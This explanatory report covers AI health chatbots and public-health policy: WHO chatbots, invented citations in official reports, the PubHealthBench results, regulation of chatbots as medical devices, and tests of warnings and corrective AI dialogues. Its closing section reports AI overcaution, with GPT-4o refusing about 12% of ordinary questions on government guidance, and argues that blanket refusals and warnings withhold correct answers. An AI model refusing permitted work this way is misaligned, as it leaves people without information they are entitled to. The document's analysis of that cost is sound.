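The WHO had warned users in a notice that S.A.R.A.H. was a prototype, that its answers might be inaccurate, and that it was not designed to give medical advice. The WHO also took no responsibility for the chatbot's answers and stated that they did not represent the organisation's views. The notice was honest, but users who chose this chatbot over ChatGPT because it belongs to the WHO may find it hard to treat its answers with that much caution.

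S.A.R.A.H. replaced Florence, an earlier digital health worker that relied on prepared material and so was less able to make things up. In *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026) analysed a survey of 416 Americans from early 2023. The researchers told participants to use Florence for at least five minutes and ask it three set questions about COVID-19 vaccines. Participants then rated the chatbot, the WHO and their own intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine or booster.

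People who found Florence competent and caring were more likely to see the WHO as willing to listen, and those who did were keener to be vaccinated. Among people who felt that COVID-19 misinformation had little to do with them, those who worried about the chatbot's privacy and security tended to have a lower opinion of the WHO. The researchers detected no such link among people who felt most affected by misinformation.

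These are correlations from a single session with no comparison group. Someone who already trusts the WHO would probably rate its chatbot generously and plan to have a booster anyway. About 84% of the participants had already had a COVID-19 vaccine, so most were considering another dose. All of them had used chatbots before and had passed attention checks, which included two questions about Florence's answers. These checks probably excluded people who ignored or misunderstood the answers.

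The survey also measured how competent Florence seemed, but not how accurate it was. In experiments with other chatbots, people rated wrong answers almost as highly as correct ones, so a good impression of an official chatbot could make its errors more persuasive. Researchers would have to randomise access to such a chatbot to find out whether it changes behaviour. Lan and colleagues cite a field trial in Argentina that did this with a different chatbot, which raised COVID-19 vaccination more than a one-way reminder did.

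### Invented references in official reports

On 22 May 2025 the White House published the *Make America Healthy Again* (MAHA) report, which set out the administration's view of why American children have so much chronic disease. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the papers the report cited did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told NOTUS she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report attributed to her. Harold Farber, a children's lung specialist, had not written the paper on asthma drugs listed under his name.

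Other references were real but did not support the text. The report cited a review of antidepressants for a claim about psychotherapy, but a researcher who worked on the review said it had not covered psychotherapy.

The White House blamed formatting for the fake citations in the MAHA report, and HHS said it had corrected minor errors and left the substance unchanged. But Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, found that officials replaced the fake citations with sources that backed the report's findings and, in some places, changed how they presented those findings. Correcting formatting would not have required those changes in presentation. Looking for a source after writing the conclusion also makes it easy to choose one that agrees and overlook others that do not.

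The government has not explained how the references got into the report. When reporters asked about AI, the White House press secretary referred them to HHS. Experts told Tuquero that titles of nonexistent papers are a common sign of AI-generated text. *The Washington Post* found stronger evidence in some of the web links, which contained a tag that ChatGPT adds when it cites a source. Someone almost certainly used ChatGPT to gather at least part of the reference list. The tags do not show whether AI wrote any of the report itself or supplied its conclusions.

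The government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte about 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a plan, published in May 2025, to deal with shortages of health workers. That November *The Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of the plan's citations were false. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had not used AI to write the plan, but had used it selectively to support a small number of citations.

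In July 2025, employees of the US Food and Drug Administration told CNN that Elsa, the agency's new AI assistant, had made up studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency's head, Marty Makary, said that he had not heard those concerns and that using Elsa was voluntary. According to R&D World, HHS has since given all its employees ChatGPT and advised them to consult original sources before making important decisions.

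### What checking before publication would have caught

The invented papers were the easiest errors to find in the MAHA report. The report had 522 footnotes, according to *The Washington Post*, so one person spending two minutes on each could have looked up every cited paper in about 17 hours.

A spot check would have been much less reliable. If m of a report's n references are fake and someone checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is roughly

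1 − (1 − k / n)^m

With 7 fakes among 522 references, a random check of 50 has about a 51% chance of finding at least one (1 − (1 − 50 / 522)⁷). Software can check the whole list first, but a person still has to look up the references it flags, because free tools also reject many genuine ones.

The misused antidepressant review exists, so looking up its title would not have revealed the error. Someone had to compare the review with the sentence that cited it. At 20 minutes per reference, checking all 522 this way would take one person about 174 hours, or more than four working weeks. That is a modest amount of work for a report meant to guide national policy, and several people could share it. The government could have reduced it further by starting with the claims most likely to affect treatment.

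The CDC page would pass the first check and much of the second, because many of its references are real and some of its quotations are accurate. Its main faults are what it leaves out and the standard of proof it demands, which only someone who knows the wider research is likely to notice. The CDC employs such people, but nobody consulted the agency's career scientists before the page changed, according to Axios' *CDC changes website to promote debunked vaccines-autism link* (2025), which cites *The Washington Post*.

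## How health agencies have responded, and whether the measures work

Health agencies can correct their own web pages, but they don't control the companies that produce most AI health answers. They have responded by testing the companies' models, publishing guidance for developers, tracking false claims and regulating some products as medical devices. Many of these measures rely on warnings or corrections, which researchers have tested in experiments. No one seems to have measured how any agency's response to AI errors affected vaccine uptake.

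### Testing models against official guidance

The UK Health Security Agency, which deals with infectious diseases and environmental hazards, has built PubHealthBench, a benchmark that measures how accurately LLMs answer questions about official advice. To make it, Harris, Grayson and colleagues (2025, *Healthy LLMs?*) collected 1,150 guidance documents from the government's website and split them into about 20,000 passages. They used LLMs to pick out the passages that contained a recommendation and to write two questions about each passage, each question with one right answer and six wrong ones. Filtering left 8,090 questions from 687 documents, on subjects from vaccination to heatwaves. Because software does nearly all of this work, the agency can rebuild the test when its advice changes.

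Experts reviewed 800 of the questions and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, usually because two answers were equally good. A model that answered every valid question correctly would still give the expected answer to only about half of those, so the highest realistic score is about 97% (94.5 + 5.5 / 2). Five people with no public health training scored 88% on a sample of 600 questions. They could use a search engine but no AI, and the researchers encouraged them to spend no more than two minutes on each question.

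Harris and colleagues tested 24 models without web search. They also asked the models 760 of the questions without the answer options, and used another LLM to judge whether each reply agreed with the guidance. The table shows the results for four of the models on those 760 questions.

| Model | With answer options | Without options | Without options, guidance meant for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
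| o1 | 92% | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 81% | 19% | 38% |

The three large models beat the people with search engines on multiple-choice questions. No model scored above 74% once the answer options were removed, and the score of the best multiple-choice performer fell the most of the three. This supports the suspicion that multiple-choice tests, such as the large vaccine benchmark, overstate how well models answer the public. The models' main faults were leaving out or contradicting part of the guidance, and o1's errors were often about timing. But answers could also fail for adding recommendations that weren't in the guidance, so o1's 26% failure rate doesn't measure how many of its answers would have harmed someone.

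In a July 2026 follow-up, *Healthier LLMs*, the same team (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 downloadable models passages retrieved from the guidance. Ten of them, including some small enough to run on a laptop, now scored between 95.6% and 99.5% on the multiple-choice questions. An agency that wants its own question-answering service therefore doesn't need the largest model, and can update the service by replacing a document.

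When the questions had no answer options, the larger models usually covered the main points of the guidance, but even the best model kept to the relevant passage in only 64% of its answers. The researchers failed any answer that included something outside that passage, even correct advice from another official page. The best model's other answers may therefore contain few errors, although extra advice gives readers more to misunderstand.

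The team had more trouble measuring accuracy. Two people and an LLM judged whether the parts of 100 answers that drew on the guidance were factually right. The two people's agreement scored 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the LLM's agreement with them scored only 0.06 and 0.17. Agnoli and colleagues found much better agreement between an LLM and doctors grading Google's AI Overviews, but their study used rubrics that doctors had written for each question. An agency that wants to check thousands of answers automatically will probably have to write down the specific facts to look for.

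The guidance answers every question in PubHealthBench, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system admits when the guidance doesn't cover something. A parent who asks about last week's rumour may need a system that does. Harris's and Feldman's papers don't report that any company changed a model because of its score. Other researchers have begun to use the benchmark, and *Medmarks* (2026) includes it in a collection of medical tests that anyone can run on newer models.

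### Guidance for developers and governments

The WHO published its main guidance on large multimodal models in January 2024. These models can take in more than one kind of data, such as text and images, and they include ChatGPT's successors and competitors. MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models* reports that the guidance has over 40 recommendations and lists patients looking into their own symptoms as one of five main uses.

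WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* recommends that governments offer developers public computing power and data in exchange for following ethical principles. It also recommends laws that hold models used in health care to ethical and human rights standards, whatever their level of risk. It calls for independent audits of widely used models after release, with published results. These audits would help with errors in private chats, because an auditor with access to a company's records could estimate how often its chatbot misleads people about vaccines.

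The WHO can't make governments or companies follow this advice. Its own chatbot, launched three months later, made up clinic addresses, which suggests that the advice is hard to follow even for the organisation that wrote it. The WHO's latest report on AI, announced in September (WHO, 2026), is about the ethics of health research, not chatbots that answer the public.

National authorities have mostly written for people who work in health care. The French National Authority for Health (HAS) wrote its *Initial key guiding principles for the use of generative AI in healthcare* (2026) for health and social care professionals, although it acknowledges that people can easily use general AI systems for health, a purpose nobody designed them for. In China, the National Health Commission and four other authorities issued joint opinions on promoting and regulating AI in health care, according to CCTV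 News' *Five Authorities Issue Opinions* (2025). China's 2022 rules for online consultations had already gone further by barring AI software from impersonating a doctor or treating patients in a doctor's place.

### Advice to the public, and tracking false claims

Official advice for patients on using chatbots is harder to find. The MHRA (2025), the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, cites a survey in which just under one in ten people named chatbots as their most frequent source of health information. According to Digital Health Insights, researchers wrote in *Nature* that this kind of use "represents a major gap in health policy", and they are writing their own users' guide for patients. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

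A government could also offer the public an alternative to general chatbots. The Norwegian Directorate of Health's *A Public AI Service for Health-Related Questions on Helsenorge* discusses the rules for an AI service on the country's national health website. These rules include data protection law, medical device law and the duty of professional soundness, which already applies to Norwegian health workers but not to general chatbots.

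Agencies have more experience of tracking false claims, most of it gained before people used chatbots for health. Brazil's health ministry opened a WhatsApp number in 2018 where people could forward doubtful messages, and its staff published whether the claims were true. In 2023 it started a broader programme against false claims about vaccines. The WHO's regional office for Africa and its partners set up an alliance in December 2020 that reports regularly on rumours and suggests how to answer them. In October 2021, Singapore's health minister used a law against online falsehoods to make a website carry a correction to its claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

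All of these methods start from a message that somebody has seen. Staff could catch a chatbot's error if a user forwarded it, but the user would first have to suspect that it was wrong. For most chatbot errors, the only practical way to monitor from outside is to question the chatbots regularly. Each question has to be repeated many times, because the answer can vary. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly 2% of the time, staff would have to ask it about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a wrong answer (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 0.95). Software can do that in minutes. No health agency appears to publish such checks routinely, although the UK benchmark would be a good start.

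### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Regulators in the United States, Britain and the EU can require evidence that a medical device is safe before a company sells it. All three decide whether software is a device mainly by what its maker intends it to do.

| Place | What makes software a medical device | General chatbot with no medical claims | Chatbot sold to diagnose illness or guide treatment |
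|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intended use, judged largely from the maker's claims | Usually not a device | Usually a device |
| United Kingdom | Intended medical purpose | Unlikely to be a device | Likely to be a device |
| European Union | Purpose the maker gives in labels, instructions and advertising | Usually not a device | A device, which usually needs an independent check |

Under the British approach, set out in the MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a small company's rash-checking app may need approval, while a chatbot that answers questions about rashes for millions of people doesn't need it unless its maker presents it as a medical product.

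The defence of this approach is that regulators can't review everything that contains health information. A library isn't regulated as a medical device, and a company that makes a general tool can't test every use its customers find for it. The comparison with a library was stronger when people looked up a page and applied the information themselves. A chatbot takes in a person's symptoms and recommends what to do, which is much closer to what a regulated symptom checker does.

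The MHRA has also found a practical problem with relying on intent. Its AI Airlock programme brings companies and regulators together to work through difficult products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* notes that a manufacturer's intent doesn't always determine what an LLM writes. A product intended only to explain test results can also suggest a diagnosis. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* adds that people may check a system less carefully once it has been right for a while, so human oversight that works at launch can weaken later.

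Health versions of general chatbots are the hardest to classify. OpenAI presents ChatGPT Health as a health product but states that it isn't for diagnosis or treatment. Under the MHRA's 2023 statement, a model "directed toward specifically medical purposes" is likely to be a medical device. The classification of ChatGPT Health therefore depends on whether discussing a user's symptoms and test results is a medical purpose when the company says it isn't.

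Even a broad definition of a medical device might not cover AI answers about vaccines. Telling a parent that some researchers doubt the measles vaccine looks like general information, which device law was not written to regulate, whereas telling a man with chest pain that he can wait until tomorrow looks like medical triage.

### What changed in 2026

In January the US Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Both revisions relaxed its approach to some products but set no accuracy standard for general chatbots. The legal exemption for decision-support software covers only tools for health professionals, so a company can't use it for a product that gives patients a diagnosis. In the EU, the AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but a chatbot can meet that requirement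 and still give false information about diseases such as measles.

Britain went furthest in reconsidering its rules. A national commission on AI in health care received 761 responses to its call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls often want change, so this figure doesn't show what the public thinks. The commission published its recommendations in September. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the main ones include continuous monitoring of AI medical devices in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients.

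The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). It has not yet put them into practice. Continuous monitoring could catch an update that makes a product worse, which a single check before sale can't. But medical device monitoring would cover a general chatbot only if the chatbot counted as a medical device.

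According to Chen and colleagues, who ran the chatbot trial in a Chinese hospital, California's Assembly Bill 489 prohibits developers and operators of AI systems from using words or design features that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The state boards that license doctors and other professionals can investigate and penalise violations.

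The law is easy to apply because a board can see from the screen whether a chatbot calls itself a doctor. It applies even when the advice is accurate, and a chatbot that admits to being a machine can link the MMR vaccine to autism without breaking it. A false title may not make bad advice more convincing, since a doctor's name didn't do so in Shekar and colleagues' experiment. Another good reason for the ban is that people may share more with someone they think is bound by professional rules. No study seems to have tested whether the law has changed how chatbots present themselves or how Californians use them.

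### Whether warnings work

Most chatbots carry a short warning such as "AI can make mistakes". The *Guardian* reported in February 2026 that Google's AI Overviews don't show one when a user first sees medical advice. In the same story, Pat Pataranutaporn of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that disclaimers matter because they "disrupt this automatic trust".

California already has a stricter rule on where clinics must put disclaimers. Under a law in force since January 2025, a clinic that sends a patient AI-written medical information must put a disclaimer at the start of a letter or email, and keep one on screen throughout an online chat, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the text. The law doesn't apply to Google or OpenAI.

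Even a prominent warning may not do much. Denecke and Gabarron found mixed effects when they added disclaimers to chatbot answers. The MHRA is also sceptical of disclaimers on products it regulates. In July 2026 it published guidance on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. According to *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes*, an analysis by the law firm Bristows, the regulator considers a general disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" inadequate if the maker could have reduced the risk through better design.

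Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested a much fuller warning. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups, all of which read the same five sample chatbot conversations about health. One group saw only the usual one-line disclaimer below the conversations. The other four first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of LLMs with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The cards covered either general risks or risks specific to health, and two of the four groups also learned why LLMs make such mistakes.

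The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones. Explaining how LLMs work made no clear difference. People who read the cards also leaned more towards ordinary web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship, where they still preferred AI.

Trust in AI fell most among people who knew least about it. They had trusted it more to begin with, so this is encouraging because they may most need a warning. But the cards did not make participants more confident about deciding when to use AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Even an increase in confidence would not have shown that the cards worked, because people can be confident and wrong.

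The researchers didn't ask participants to tell right answers from wrong ones, so lower trust could mean that people became more careful or that they became more suspicious of everything. Participants had also just read several examples of AI failures, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Outside an experiment, few people would read such examples before asking a health question. Because every group saw some kind of warning, the experiment can't show whether the one-line disclaimer has any effect.

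### Whether corrective conversations teach people to spot falsehoods

An agency can also try to correct a false belief after someone has picked it up. AI conversations do this well for a single claim, as Costello and colleagues showed with conspiracy theories. These conversations would be more useful if they also taught people to recognise other false claims without help.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) looked for that skill in 67 people over a month. In each of three phases, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-generated. They discussed each item with GPT-4o, which could search the web and argued for the right answer over up to nine exchanges. Then they judged new items alone.

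Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the AI's help. Without it, people did 15.3% worse on new items in the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes. The researchers think people came to depend on the AI and put less effort into judging for themselves.

That explanation is plausible but not proven. Everyone in the study used the AI, so the decline could also come from boredom after a month of similar tasks. The sample was small, and each person judged only a few items alone each time. Only some of the items concerned health, and spotting an AI-generated picture is a different skill from judging a claim about side effects. Still, the study does not support the hope that people will learn to spot falsehoods simply by having an AI correct them.

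The study's conditions were also easier than those in real life. Before it began, the AI misjudged 6 of the 55 items, and the researchers removed them. A chatbot with that error rate would have argued for the wrong answer about one time in nine, to people who were getting worse at noticing errors. A health agency would therefore need a new correction for each new rumour. An official web page may provide these corrections about as well as a chatbot, as it did in Sehgal and colleagues' trial with parents.

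### The cost of too much caution

Warnings, refusals and strict rules can prevent harm from wrong answers, but they also keep people from using correct ones. Doing nothing can be dangerous too, as Wu and colleagues showed with clinical cases. People who turn to AI because they can't afford or reach a doctor lose the most, since they can't act on "ask your doctor". A parent who gets no answer about a vaccine may ask on social media instead.

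AI companies have their own reasons to be cautious, and their lawyers may want a quite different amount of caution from a patient who has no doctor. Chen and colleagues note that, at the time of their trial, OpenAI's published rules for its models included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. The same rules required the models to offer medical information but not definitive advice, and to refer users to professionals. Chen and colleagues describe such limits as the companies' self-imposed substitute for regulation.

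On the UK benchmark, GPT-4o correctly answered 91.8% of the multiple-choice questions it attempted, but only 80.7% of all the questions, because it refused about 12% of them (1 − 80.7 / 91.8). These were ordinary questions about published government advice. GPT-4.5 refused none and scored 92.9%.

If the refused questions were no harder than the rest, GPT-4o would have answered about 11 of them correctly for each one it got wrong. More generally, suppose a share e of answers are wrong, and a refusal or warning puts people off right and wrong answers equally. The number of right answers lost for each wrong one avoided is

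(1 − e) / e

| Share of answers that are wrong (e) | Right answers lost for each wrong one avoided |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 8.2% (GPT-4o on the UK benchmark) | 11 |
| 2% | 49 |

Losing 49 right answers to prevent one wrong one might be acceptable if the wrong answer would have led someone to stop an epilepsy medicine. It is much harder to justify for routine questions about the measles vaccine, where most answers are sound and many of the people asking are undecided. As models improve, blanket caution also loses more right answers for each wrong one it prevents, because fewer answers are wrong.

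Putting warnings only on the riskiest answers means fewer people are put off correct ones. Suppose 5 answers in 100 are wrong. Warnings on all 100 would put people off 19 correct answers for each wrong one. Flagging only 10 answers, including 4 of the 5 wrong ones, would reduce that to 1.5 correct answers for each wrong one. Alber and colleagues' screen, which checks finished answers against a medical database, is one way to choose which answers to flag.
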